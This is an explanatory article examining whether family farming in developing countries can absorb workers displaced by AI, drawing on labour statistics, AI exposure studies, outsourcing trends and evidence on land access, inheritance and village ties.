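# Subsistence farming as a fallback for workers displaced by AI in developing economies

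## Subsistence farming and the idea of falling back on it

In subsistence farming, a household eats most of what it grows and sells little. Hundreds of millions of people live this way, most of them in Asia and Africa, and many city workers in those regions still have parents or siblings on a family plot. When city work runs out, some of these workers go back to the plot, which economists call return migration.

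AI has renewed interest in the idea of returning to farming. If software takes over office and call-centre work in Nairobi or Manila, the people who did that work might go home and farm. Job losses might then do less harm in a poor country than in a rich one, where hardly anyone has a farm to go to. Displaced workers are people whose jobs disappear because machines or software do them, or because demand moves to producers who use machines or software. They include a bookkeeper whose employer buys bookkeeping software and a garment worker whose factory loses a foreign buyer's orders to an automated factory elsewhere.

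### What counts as subsistence farming

Subsistence farming is hard to separate from other kinds of small farming. A smallholder works a small plot, usually under two hectares (nearly three football pitches), mostly with family labour. Many smallholders sell part of the crop, and some, such as a cocoa grower who buys all her rice, sell nearly everything. How much a family sells matters to a relative who arrives from the city without a wage. A family that eats its own maize can feed another person whatever the market price of maize, but a family that grows for sale can do so only as long as buyers pay enough.

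Statistics count plantation work as farming, but it is more like a factory job. A company or large landowner controls the land, pays a wage and can lay people off, so a plantation helps a returning worker only if it is hiring. Few people hold such jobs. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the share of men and women who work in agriculture as employees was below 10% in most countries in 2023.

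The closest alternative to farming as a fallback is informal work in the city, such as street vending, casual building labour or any other work without a contract, social insurance or registration. Workers can take it up without land or the bus fare to a farm. Informal work is also the norm in poor countries, both on and off farms. According to the United Nations' *Decent work and employment*, 57.8% of the world's workers were in informal employment in 2024, as were nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa.

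*Only farming gets the “subsistence” label* (2026), an essay in an agricultural technology newsletter, points out that nobody speaks of subsistence plumbing or subsistence consulting. Its example is an Indian farmer with 0.7 hectares, half of what his grandfather worked. He earns about 5,300 rupees (roughly $55) a month, can barely feed his family, and looks for off-farm work, which is often very hard to find. The typical small farmer is therefore already looking for the kind of job that the displaced worker has lost.

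### How many people farm, and on how much land

The usual measure is the farm share, the percentage of employed people who work mainly in agriculture, including forestry and fishing. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, estimates it. The United Nations' *Employment by economic activity* (2025) puts the global farm share at 36.5% in 2005 and 32.7% in 2010. By 2023 it had fallen to 26.1%, or 916 million people, according to FAO.

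Agriculture employs a smaller share of workers in richer countries. In the World Bank's low-income group, close to three in five employed people worked in agriculture in 2019, according to IndexMundi's *Low income* tables of World Bank data. In rich countries the share is about 3%, according to the chart site Voronoi. Middle-income countries lie in between. IICA's *Employment in the agri-food sector* (2024) reports that the whole food system, including processing, transport and shops, employs 39% of their workers, so farming alone must employ fewer. The share also varies widely between countries at similar income levels. HistorySaid's *Organisation of Islamic Cooperation* table for 2025 lists Bangladesh at 44.3% and Egypt at 17.5%, though both are lower-middle-income countries.

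*The Global Jobs Challenge*, a World Bank note by Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026), puts agriculture at almost half of employment in sub-Saharan Africa and over a quarter in both South Asia and East Asia.

All of these numbers are estimates. Where countries lack recent surveys, the ILO fills the gaps with a model. According to the notes that Our World in Data reprints with the series, the modeled values are highly uncertain and unsuitable for ranking countries. Countries also differ in how they treat unpaid family workers in their statistics, and a son or daughter who returns to the family farm tends to become one.

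Most of the world's farms are tiny. In *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021) used agricultural censuses and household surveys to estimate that there are more than 608 million farms. About 510 million (84%) were under two hectares. These small farms covered around 12% of farmland and produced roughly 35% of the world's food by value. The paper also corrects the common claim that smallholders grow 80% of the world's food. That figure is for family farms, which can be very large.

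FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) uses newer data and counts slightly fewer farms, 571 million. About 85% are again under two hectares, but in this estimate they occupy 9% of the land and supply around 16% of the world's dietary energy from crops. The drop from 35% to 16% does not mean small farming has declined, because the older figure measures monetary value and the newer one measures calories. Both global figures understate the importance of small farms in developing economies. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, farms under two hectares produce nearly 60% of the food, according to FAO.

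The most relevant figure for a displaced worker returning home to farm is the size of a typical farm, which is already small in lower-middle-income countries. FAO estimates that the median farm there covers 0.6 hectares, compared with 13.5 hectares in rich countries.

### The household split between village and city

Most people who return to farming kept ties to their village while they were away. In circular migration, people move to the city for a season or for some years, go home, and leave again. They send money to the village, where those who stay raise the children, look after the old and keep the land in use. Migration can then be seen as a household's decision to earn in two places, so that a drought or a layoff cuts only one income.

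Gödecke and Waibel (2010), in *Is agriculture a good shock absorber for economic crisis?*, studied one such village, Sab Jaroen, some 350 km north of Bangkok. They interviewed all 73 households in 2008 and again in 2009, after the global slowdown had reached Thailand. Poverty surveys often leave out anyone who spends fewer than, say, 180 days a year in the village, but Gödecke and Waibel counted everyone whom the household head regarded as a member, and called the result a "multi-location" household. Almost 60% of the households had at least one member away.

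Before the slowdown, 7% of village households had sent money to their migrants in town. Afterwards 22% did, and the average sum doubled. When asked where they would turn if they needed money, 40% of migrants named only people from their village, and 11% had nobody to ask. These percentages come from one village in a mild recession, so they will not carry over to other places. Still, the village can evidently support a worker who stays in the city, so a study that counts only workers who return home will miss part of the fallback.

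In the same data, however, each extra month of migration per household member was associated with about 7% more income per person, though Gödecke and Waibel acknowledge that families that send migrants may differ in other ways. If this link is even partly causal, the village loses an income when a migrant loses a city job, and has another person to feed if the migrant then comes home.

### Where the idea comes from

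"Shock absorber" is a phrase from the study of recessions. Gödecke and Waibel took their question from earlier research on how people coped with the East Asian crisis of the late 1990s, including a 2002 study of farm households in Indonesia and Thailand by Fabrizio Bresciani and colleagues. They understood this research to show that migrants could partly soften a national slump by returning to the households they were born into. From their own study, they concluded more narrowly that migrants from Sab Jaroen turned to the village mainly for financial help during the slowdown.

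The other source is the argument that poorer countries will lose fewer jobs to AI, or lose them later. A smaller share of their workforce does desk work that software can do, and low wages mean employers save less by automating. Patchy telecoms and a shortage of digital records about local law, markets and languages slow automation further. The usual exceptions are countries such as India and the Philippines, which sell clerical and call-centre work abroad, and countries that rely on remittances. Chrimes and colleagues add that the sectors the World Bank hopes will create jobs, including agribusiness, may be less open to automation than others.

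The argument about timing is plausible, but it does not depend on farming. It concerns how many people lose their jobs, while the fallback claim concerns what happens to those who do. A country could lose few jobs and still have no land for the people who held them. Treating the two claims as one makes poor countries look doubly protected, when each protection still needs its own evidence.

### From a lost job to a harvest

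Taken apart, the fallback claim is a chain of five steps.

1. **The city job goes.** If AI takes few jobs in poorer countries, nobody needs the fallback and the rest of the chain is idle.
2. **The worker travels home.** This fails if most people who lose city jobs look for other work in the city. *Financial Crises, Poverty, and Income Distribution* describes just that in past crises, with laid-off formal workers crowding into informal markets and putting pressure on the people already there.
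3. **The worker gets access to land.** The step breaks if the family has sold its plot or split it among too many heirs, or if the worker grew up in the city and has no village to go to.
4. **The family shares the harvest.** Economists call this output sharing: relatives eat from the common crop whatever each of them added to it. It fails if relatives turn the newcomer away, or if so many people come back that each share gets too thin.
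5. **The worker survives on it.** A bad monsoon can break this step, and so can a plot that was too small to begin with. Over a longer period, so could competition from large automated farms, if it takes away the cash that small farmers need for seed and fertiliser.

Each step applies only to the people who got through the previous one, so the losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of displaced workers go home, 80% of those find land, 80% of those get a share of the crop, and 80% of those can live on it. Although most people get through each step, the farm supports only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of displaced workers. The other 59% need something else. Some will do well in other city jobs, but they should not be counted as people the farm supported.

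Whether the fallback works depends on how long the worker needs it. A family may feed a brother for one season on stored rice and goodwill, and that can be enough if the factory reopens in the spring. But AI may remove jobs permanently, and then the fourth and fifth steps have to hold every year.

### Survival, employment and a decent living

Saying that agriculture "absorbs" workers can mean at least three different things, and a returning worker may be absorbed in one sense but not another.

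The lowest test of a fallback is survival, which means the worker gets enough to eat. The second is employment, which means the worker has a job as statisticians define one. The ILO series counts people who produce goods or services "for pay or profit". Read strictly, that excludes people who grow food only for their own families, although countries apply the rule differently. The last test is a decent living, which requires an income that also covers school fees, medicine and a bad year.

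The employment test is easy to pass and not very informative. Lennon (2026) reports that the ILO's latest *Employment and Social Trends* projects a stable world unemployment rate of about 4.9%, or 186 million people, while progress toward decent work has stalled. A bank clerk who loses her job and starts weeding her uncle's beans for a share of what he sells may not be counted in that rate. If AI pushed large numbers of people back into farming, a poor country's unemployment rate might barely change.

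Bangladesh gives an idea of what can happen when farming absorbs workers but does little to raise their incomes. The Financial Express' *Agri absorbs more workers as manufacturing slows* reports that around seven in ten new jobs there were in farming over the period covered by a World Bank study. Between 2016 and 2024, farming added 4.2 million jobs for women, which more than offset the roughly 1.1 million they lost in industry and 0.8 million in services. But the study found that the shift into low-productivity farm work had weakened labour income growth and slowed the fall in poverty, leaving households with little room to absorb another shock.

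Farming a family plot does not guarantee even survival. FAO reports that small farmers and their households make up most of the world's poor and a disproportionate share of the 2.3 billion people who were moderately or severely short of food in 2023. Many of the families that would have to take in displaced workers do not reliably have enough to eat now.

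## Which workers in poorer countries AI could displace

In poorer countries, AI could mostly displace office workers such as clerks, call-centre agents, bookkeepers and junior programmers. They make up a small part of the workforce, and few resemble the builders, factory hands and casual labourers who have usually gone back to farming when city work ran out. Up to late 2026, the clearest effect on these office workers is that employers advertise fewer junior posts, and there is less evidence of mass layoffs.

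### Measuring exposure

Most forecasts start from exposure, the extent to which AI could do or help with a job's tasks. Researchers take an official list of occupations, split each one into tasks, and have people or an AI model score how much of each task AI could do. They combine the scores for each occupation and look up how many people in a country work in it.

*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study by ILO and World Bank researchers, estimates how exposed jobs in 135 countries are to generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. Its scores come from an index that the ILO built with a Polish research institute, using nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's job classification, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI modelling.

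The index also measures how much scores vary across a job's tasks, because an average score cannot show whether AI would replace a worker or help her. Suppose a payroll clerk has four tasks with invented scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 out of 1. AI could do much of each task, so the index would class her job as at risk of automation. An office manager whose tasks score 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 could hand over the report-writing but would still have to deal with the staff. The index would class that job as one where AI would mostly help the worker, which economists call augmentation.

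The study then adjusts for internet access, since a worker who is offline cannot use a chatbot. Where household surveys don't record internet access, Gmyrek and colleagues predicted it from traits such as age, schooling and occupation. Their predictions were correct 83% of the time where they could check them. In Mali, for example, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access, so about 1.2% of workers hold an exposed job and could use AI in it.

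Exposure does not measure jobs lost, because an employer may find that a clerk costs less than the software or may never have heard of it. Use of AI varies far more between countries than exposure does. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, exposure is about three times as high in rich countries as in low-income ones, but internet users in rich countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT.

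The scores are also based on the assumption that a job consists of the same tasks everywhere. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich ones. When they adjusted for this, countries such as Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped well down the exposure ranking. Standard figures therefore probably overstate how much today's AI could affect jobs there. However, the scores date from 2025, and AI has become more capable since, which would tend to make them understate its effects.

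Another gap in the index matters more for factory workers. The index measures only whether AI could do a worker's own tasks, so it misses garment workers who lose their jobs because a foreign buyer has moved its orders to an automated plant.

### The "small buffer"

According to the World Bank's report, generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make workers noticeably more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries (World Bank 2026). In a workforce of 20 million, 4.5% is 900,000 people. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that the share at risk is smaller in low-income countries alone, under 3% of employment for both men and women.

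The World Bank's exposure charts use the same ILO scores as Gmyrek and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Gmyrek and colleagues found that patchy internet protects very few of the jobs at risk of automation, because the workers in the office jobs that AI could most easily take over are generally online already. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% hold jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of those workers are online. Lack of internet mainly holds back workers whom AI could help, such as those in shops and vehicles. Across the countries with usable data, 441.8 million jobs could benefit from AI, but the workers in 66.9 million of them have no internet. Job losses could therefore come before the productivity gains.

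The reasoning is sensible, but the data are indirect. The surveys mostly record whether a worker's household is online or whether the worker uses devices in daily life. A clerk may have a smartphone at home but fill in paper ledgers at work, and working on paper still protects her job.

### Software that is not AI

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) covers every kind of machine and software, because a payroll clerk who loses her job to an ordinary accounting package needs a fallback as much as one who loses it to a chatbot. The researchers used an AI model to assess 18,797 work tasks separately for each of 124 countries, based on whether available technology could take over a substantial part of each task at a reasonable cost under local conditions.

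The exposed share of tasks runs from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These are shares of a standard American list of tasks, not of workers, so they aren't comparable with the World Bank's 4.5%. In low-income countries, simple rule-based software could do more than half of the exposed tasks, such as routing insurance claims, compared with about a quarter in rich countries. AI is central to roughly 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

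Garg and colleagues also found that in every country, the tasks in which AI would only replace workers outnumber those in which it would only support them, and that this imbalance is greatest in poorer countries. In about half of exposed tasks, AI could do either, depending on how employers organise the work.

This seems to contradict the World Bank, which estimates that AI could help more than three jobs for every one it puts at risk. Part of the difference arises because the Atlas includes conventional software, much of which does a task outright. That cannot explain all of it, because Garg and colleagues found that AI itself leans towards replacing labour in low- and middle-income countries. The results also differ because the ILO index infers that AI could help a job when scores vary across its tasks, while the Atlas assesses one task at a time, and a job can survive the loss of several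 tasks.

Neither approach has a record of predicting job losses in poorer countries. Garg and colleagues tested their scores against the technology that firms use, and scores tailored to each country did better than fixed ones in 11 of 12 countries. That is decent evidence about where machines will spread, but it doesn't show how many people will lose work as a result.

### When local employers automate

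AI could displace workers from poorer countries in three ways. Local employers could automate, foreign customers could stop buying work from these countries, and migrants could lose their jobs abroad and send less money home.

The first route, in which employers replace workers with AI, has limited reach for now. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, according to the World Bank. Self-employed workers, such as a woman who runs a food stall, have no employer to replace them. About 20% of formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. Only 10% used AI agents or had automated a process with AI, compared with 24% in the United States. Few of the firms expected AI to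 reduce their own staff.

Job advertisements show the same gap. In a comparison of 84 economies between 2021 and 2025, cited by the World Bank, postings for easily replaced roles fell clearly in rich countries after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In other countries, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

That average includes declines in places with many office jobs. In China, a study of online job postings from 2018 to 2024 found that generative AI reduced hiring, especially for entry-level, well-paid and high-education positions in bigger, richer cities. In South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace. In India, the decline was also largest for beginners.

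These studies compare occupations or firms that are more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, which removes the effect of a general downturn but cannot fully rule out a slump specific to software companies. They also rely on online job advertisements, which miss most informal hiring, and the World Bank warns that the data do not fully represent poorer countries.

Some reports also describe outright layoffs, though these are weaker evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Workers In China Fear Being Replaced Amid Rising AI Impact On Jobs* (2026) opens with Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace programmers. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. The timing suggests AI played a part, but a firm that cuts that many people may have several reasons, and it can easily blame AI.

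Layoffs and reduced hiring affect the farm fallback differently. A laid-off clerk loses an income and may have to leave the city. A graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job, so she is not strictly a displaced worker, and she may still live with her parents. If AI mostly reduces hiring, some of the young people it affects will never leave the village, so they will not be counted as returning to it.

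### When foreign customers stop buying

AI could also displace workers in business process outsourcing, the industry that sells call-centre and clerical work from India and the Philippines to customers abroad. Those customers can automate the work at home and cancel their contracts, however advanced technology is in the workers' own country.

The largest reported declines are in freelance work. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betai and Chen, which found that after ChatGPT's launch, outsourced positions on a large online marketplace fell by 39% on average and the value of contracts by 48%. The sharpest drops were in skills that AI could automate. The marketplace's clients are mainly in rich countries, and its leading suppliers of labour are in developing ones. The World Bank reports a fall of the same size but dates it to 2025. Freelancers on a website are easier to drop than a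 call centre with a multi-year contract, so these figures probably overstate the decline in the rest of the outsourcing industry.

The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in late 2026. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it employed about 1.9 million people and earned US$40 billion in 2025, but identifies entry-level jobs as vulnerable. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites an industry group's count of 1.68 million full-time staff in contact centres and related services, with hires up 4%. The group has an interest in reporting good news, but a collapse in employment would be hard to hide in a headcount.

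However, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes revenue rising while employment growth slows. The outgoing head of the main industry association said its strategy had moved from adding staff to building AI skills (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

AI could reduce the need for customer-service agents by making each one more productive. A study of 5,179 agents, 83% of them outside the United States, found that an AI assistant raised the rate at which they resolved problems by 14%, and by 34% for novices. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites the study as a sign of AI's benefits for workers, and it may be one. But if each agent resolves 14% more problems, the same number of problems needs about 12% fewer agents. Employment then holds steady only if customers send more work, as they have so far.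 Studies of the net effect disagree. The World Bank cites some in which AI increased outsourcing, some that found no measurable effect, and some that found losses.

India's hiring slowdown is also linked to firms' ties abroad. World Bank data on about 196,000 South Asian firms show that job postings fell by 1.6% more at firms at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than at firms at the 25th. The drop was larger at firms with strong ties abroad, especially local branches of multinationals, which can easily move automated tasks between countries. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation as starting to replace tasks in both countries, which fits a gradual decline in jobs better than sudden mass layoffs.

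AI may not cause all future job losses in the call centre industry. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that India and the Philippines are preparing to fight American plans to restrict offshore call centres. If such a law passes and employment then falls, it will be difficult to separate the law's effect from AI's.

The case that AI could displace factory workers is mostly theoretical so far. Cheap labour has drawn factories to poor countries, and smart robots could make it less important. The Center for Global Development thinks AI is already eroding that advantage, though it expects garment-making to stay mostly human for a while because fabric is awkward to handle. Nobody appears to have tied a wave of factory closures in a developing country to AI. Industrial employment among Bangladeshi women fell between 2016 and 2024, for instance, but generative AI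 was not in general use for most of that period.

### When migrants lose jobs abroad

The third route has the least evidence. If AI displaced Nepalis working in the Gulf or Filipinos working in Hong Kong, they would send less money home, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

AI may be slow to displace migrant workers, because many of them build, clean, cook or look after people, and generative AI does none of these things. The Center for Global Development expects demand for care work to grow in ageing rich countries, and points out that language rules and licensing exams are the barriers that keep migrants out. Japan has admitted only a few thousand nurses and care workers since 2008 under its agreements with the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam, because candidates must pass Japanese exams in Japanese. Germany relaxed its rules and issued about 200,000 work visas in the first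 year. Migrants in office jobs are more vulnerable to AI, and capable robots would change the outlook for all migrants.

### Office workers and the usual returnees

Clerical workers are the most exposed to automation, followed at some distance by professionals. Women and young people hold a disproportionate share of these jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that in upper-middle-income countries, about 10% of female workers are at risk, compared with 6% of men, and 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 are at risk, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65.

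The same study used survey records of nearly 1.4 million workers, in countries at all income levels, to estimate how workers' traits relate to the risk. Among people alike in age, schooling, sex and sector, those living in towns have about 27% higher odds of holding an at-risk job rather than a little-exposed one. Differences between sectors are far larger. The estimates imply that the odds for someone in finance or business services are about 16 times those of a similar person in construction, and about 10 times those of one in manufacturing.

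Exposed workers also tend to come from better-off households. In Senegal, AI could do or help with the work of 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households but only 6% in the poorest fifth. Some exposed workers are employed by the state, which may be slower than a private firm to cut its payroll.

The workers who usually return to farming differ from those AI could displace. They include dry-season construction labourers, garment machinists and porters paid by the day. They often have little schooling and have farmed before, and they lose work when the economy slows, regardless of what software can do. Evidence from past returns to farming is mainly about these workers. A young accounts assistant with a degree may have grown up in a city and never planted rice, and her family may have paid for her schooling so that she would not have to.

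A laid-off clerk with some savings and a diploma may be able to wait for another office job or take a worse one, such as shop work. Taking the shop job could push out someone with less schooling, who might then return to farming. If the clerk also stops paying her cleaner and puts off building an extra room, the cleaner and a builder lose work too. AI could therefore send people back to farms without automating their own jobs. These indirect moves back to farming are plausible, but they would be hard to trace to AI, and the exposure figures do not include them.

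The contrast between the two groups holds only while AI does mainly desk work. The World Bank modelled two paths to 2035. On the slower path, which it considers more likely, about 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries becomes exposed to AI, but most manual work does not. On the faster path, AI can also do physical tasks, and three-quarters of occupations and more than 50% of employment become exposed. The newly exposed jobs would include many in factories and some in farming.

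## Who still has land and family to return to

A city worker who wants to return to farming needs a claim to some land and relatives who will share the harvest. The worker must also know how to farm, be strong enough to do it, have money for seed and for food until the crop comes in, and be safe and welcome in the village. No survey measures all these conditions for the same people, so the evidence comes from separate studies, mostly of villagers or of migrants in general. These studies provide fairly good evidence about access to land but poor evidence about farming skill.

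### A claim to land

Many rural families own no land. In India, about 46% of rural households were landless in 2011, according to WID.world's *Land Inequality in India* (2026), which summarises a study of about 270,000 villages in ten large states. The share may have changed since then. Landlessness tends to be higher in villages with more people from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, India's official categories for groups at the bottom of or outside the caste order.

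Some of these households run shops or drive taxis and have no interest in farming, but landlessness is also common among families that live from agriculture. *Land Inequality in the Developing World* (Bauluz, Govind and colleagues, 2020) found that about a third of agricultural households own no land, based on surveys from 17 developing countries. A family that lives on wages from other people's fields can house a returning relative and perhaps help them find farm work, but it has no crops of its own to share.

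Governments rarely give land to people who have none. Nepal's constitution gives landless Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, a right to land from the state. Fewer than 1% of them received any in 11 years, according to a 2026 report by the Nepali news site Online Khabar.

The best figures on urban households come from Africa. *Africa's Changing Farmland Ownership* (Jayne, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2015) used national health surveys in which urban and rural households answered the same question about farmland.

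| Country and survey year | Urban households that own farmland | Rural households that own farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 2008 | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Kenya, 2009 | 35.3% | 78.1% |
| Malawi, 2010 | 38.6% | 87.4% |
| Rwanda, 2010 | 48.6% | 86.8% |
| Tanzania, 2010 | 37.9% | 87.4% |
| Zambia, 2013–14 | 24.8% | 88.1% |

In these six countries, between a quarter and a half of urban households owned some farmland. The share had fallen slightly in Tanzania and Zambia since earlier surveys and risen in Malawi. The share is probably lower in the biggest cities, where most office jobs are. Tanzania's National Bureau of Statistics found in the 2012 census that 24% of households in Dar es Salaam owned land or a farm, compared with about 70% nationally.

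Land ownership can understate how many people have land to return to. A clerk who owns no land could still go home and farm their father's plot. *Less than half of Kenyans own homes, land*, in People Daily, reports that more than half of adults in Kenya's 2022 health survey personally owned neither a house nor land, but many of them must have parents who do. Ownership can also overstate access, because some "urban" households live in villages that statisticians have reclassified as towns, and some city owners are investors who bought a farm far from their relatives.

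Customary rules in much of Africa once reserved land for a community's current and future generations. Jayne and colleagues describe a widespread breakdown of these rules. In Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia, local and foreign buyers have negotiated with chiefs for land and then converted much of it to private title, leaving chiefs with less land to give returning migrants.

A worker with no claim to land could rent a plot. African studies cited by Jayne and colleagues show that tenants usually own less land and are poorer than their landlords, so poor people do rent. But the worker would have to pay the rent from the crop or savings. *Tenant Farmers in Dire Straits in Telangana, Survey Finds* (Pulipaka, 2026) reports that rising lease costs and poor access to aid have deepened tenants' financial distress in Telangana, a state in southern India.

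### Daughters and wives

A woman often has a weaker claim to family land than her brother. *Entitled to Property* (2021), a study of Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh and Jain households, draws on a 1999 survey of rural India in which only 3.44% of 3,463 women had inherited any land. The survey predates a 2005 reform that gave Hindu daughters across India the same right as sons to ancestral property.

Change since then looks slow. Women's share of India's farm holdings has risen from 11.72% in 2015–16 to 11.98%, according to Kumar (2026) in *Women's Land Holdings Show Marginal Rise in Agri Ministry Report*. Singh and Konsam (2026), in *India's women farmers are finally being recognised*, report that women make up 60% of the farm workforce but hold under 15% of land titles. They also describe a new law in Maharashtra that gives women farmers certificates, which should help them get credit, insurance and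 subsidies but do not give them land or the right to inherit it.

Inheritance customs vary, and in parts of Malawi and Ghana, families pass land down through the mother's line. In *Gender Inequalities in Ownership and Control of Land in Africa*, Doss, Kovarik and colleagues point out that no evidence supports the popular claim that women own less than 2% of the world's land.

Land titles are also a poor guide to who has land where most of it is unregistered. *Beyond Ownership* (2017), a study of six sub-Saharan countries, therefore looked at other land rights as well as reported ownership, and still found significant gaps between men and women. A woman may farm a field through marriage, for example, and lose it if the marriage ends. A woman who returns from the city single or divorced may need her father's or brother's permission to farm.

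### Relatives who will share

Gödecke and Waibel found that in Sab Jaroen, the Thai village that sent more money to its migrants during the slowdown of 2008–09, 40% of migrants would ask only fellow villagers for money and 11% had nobody to ask. The rest, about half, could name somebody outside the village, such as a friend or workmate in the city.

The survey probably overstates how many migrants have family support. Household heads decided who counted as a member, so a son who had quarrelled with his parents or lost touch with them may not have been surveyed. The survey also missed families that had sold their property and left the village.

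Gödecke and Waibel also mapped who helped whom in the fields without pay. The helpers were mostly households that lived only from farming and had no migrants. A migrant's family may therefore be able to send him money but have few neighbours who would help him harvest a crop.

Relatives can support a returning worker only from the income they still have. In 2020 Nipon Poapongsakorn, an economist at the Thailand Development Research Institute, told Asia Times that 65% of rural household income in Thailand came from outside farming, up from about 45% in the late 1990s. He said unemployed people who came home would have to live off the other 35%. That is about right for a family whose outside income was the money the migrant sent home, but too pessimistic for one with a daughter who still earns a wage in the local town.

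Workers born in the city may have no relatives with land to return to. In poorer countries, births now add more to the growth of cities, relative to the countryside, than migration does. In *Minor contribution of migration to urbanization in low- and middle-income countries*, Menashe-Oren and Bocquier projected urban and rural populations from births and deaths alone, and attributed any difference from the actual numbers to migration or the reclassification of villages as towns. Births and deaths explained more of urbanisation between 1985 and 2015 than migration and reclassification combined. The World Bank reports that births in excess of deaths increasingly drive Africa's urban growth, especially in towns and outside East Africa.

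Natural growth includes the children of migrants, however, and many of them have grandparents on a farm. In *Beyond the urban–rural divide*, Robinson and Riedl (2026) surveyed 472 Nairobi residents about their contact with the village, money they sent there, whether they expected help from it in a crisis, and spiritual ties such as the wish to be buried on family land. Among migrants, these ties were no weaker in those who had lived in the city for many years. They were weaker among people born in Nairobi and declined further with each generation, though spiritual ties lasted longest. Migrants who have worked in the city for decades may therefore have a better fallback than their children who were born there.

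Some migrants go back in middle age. In Africa, more men aged 35 to 54 leave cities than move to them, according to Menashe-Oren and Bocquier's *Internal migration does not shape rural and urban population structure*. The figures do not show how many of these men farm or whether they left because they had lost a job.

### Skill, strength and money for the first season

There is little evidence on how well returning workers can farm. Asia Times mentions anecdotal reports that Thais who returned during the Covid-19 pandemic had forgotten some of what they knew about farming. Some city people already farm, however. In Ghana, the number of working-age urban residents whose main job was farming rose by 80% between 2005 and 2013, while the urban working-age population grew by 50%, according to Jayne and colleagues. Some of that increase may reflect villages being reclassified as towns. In Mali,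 the number of such residents fell by more than half between 1998 and 2009.

People who return to their villages may know how to grow rice but be unable to do a full day's work in the field. Zhang Wei and Lee report in *Who Will Till the Land?* that in China's poorer central and western regions, people mostly return because of an injury, poor health or a relative who needs care. Others come home for good when they are too old for city employers.

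A returning worker also needs money before the first harvest. Thai farmers usually start planting their main rice crop in May, so a worker laid off in August may have to wait until the next year to plant it. The family may not be able to lend much in the meantime. More than half of Indian farm families were in debt in 2019, with an average loan of 74,121 rupees (about $1,000 at the time), according to Zee Business. It also cites a second official survey that found 40.3% of cultivator households in debt in mid-2018, so the share depends on who counts as a farmer.

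Land can serve as security for a loan, but many plots are worth too little to secure one. Bauluz and colleagues found that farm households with land worth less than $1,000, adjusted for local prices, made up 13.1% of the total in Vietnam, 15.3% in China and 68.6% in Malawi.

### A welcome in the village

A legal right to a field is of little use if the neighbours are hostile. Robinson and Riedl explain that in Kenya, city residents maintain their standing in their home villages by sending money, supporting local projects and attending funerals. Many Nairobi residents told the researchers they also did this to avoid being accused of using supernatural powers. Other research they cite describes people who left their villages because of such threats, and who presumably cannot easily go back. After Kenya's disputed 2007 election, by contrast, villages were a refuge. City residents lost access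 to work or needed to escape violence, and money that usually went from city to countryside began to flow the other way.

Landless workers who return home may depend on a large landowner for work. In the Indian villages that WID.world describes, the largest landowner holds about 12% of the land on average, and in some villages one owner holds more than half. For a low-caste family, going home can mean asking for work from the landowner their parents worked for. No survey appears to measure how many migrants would refuse to do that.

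### China's contracted farmland

China gives rural migrants a more secure claim to farmland than most countries do. Village collectives own the land, and households hold long contracts to farm it, which the government has promised to extend for another 30 years. A household may lease its plot to a neighbour or a company but cannot sell it to an outsider. Under the household registration system, or *hukou*, migrants stay registered in their home village even after decades in the city. A 2018 change to the land contracting law bars officials from making migrants give up their plots as a condition of urban registration.

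Zhang Wei and Lee estimate that China had nearly 300 million rural migrant workers in 2025, about 41% of its workforce. Many of them cannot fully use urban pensions or state schools, and their land at home partly makes up for this. Few have accepted offers of urban registration, and resistance to rural land seizures has surged in recent years. Zhang Wei and Lee interpret both as a deliberate hedge against losing city work, though some villagers may also be holding out for better compensation.

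Despite the guarantee, some migrants may have no land to farm when they return. Most villages have stopped redividing land as families grow, so younger children depend on their parents' share, and a woman who marries into another village may get nothing there. If the household has leased out its plot for ten years, a returning worker can collect rent but may not be able to plant until the lease ends. Younger migrants are also less attached to their villages, according to Zhang Wei and Lee.

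### Insurance or an asset to sell

Chinese scholars have argued for decades about whether this land should stay off the market. Wen Tiejun, an economist who taught at Renmin University in Beijing, defends the system, arguing that China has so many villagers and so little land that a plot is more useful as social security than as a business asset, and that villages have repeatedly taken in people whom the cities could not employ. He Xuefeng, a rural sociologist at Wuhan University, emphasises that migrant families get by on two incomes, with the parents farming while their grown children work in the city. He expects that if families could sell their land, some would do so to pay for an illness or a wedding, and would have neither a job nor a field when the next slump came. He points to the slums of India and Latin America as a warning.

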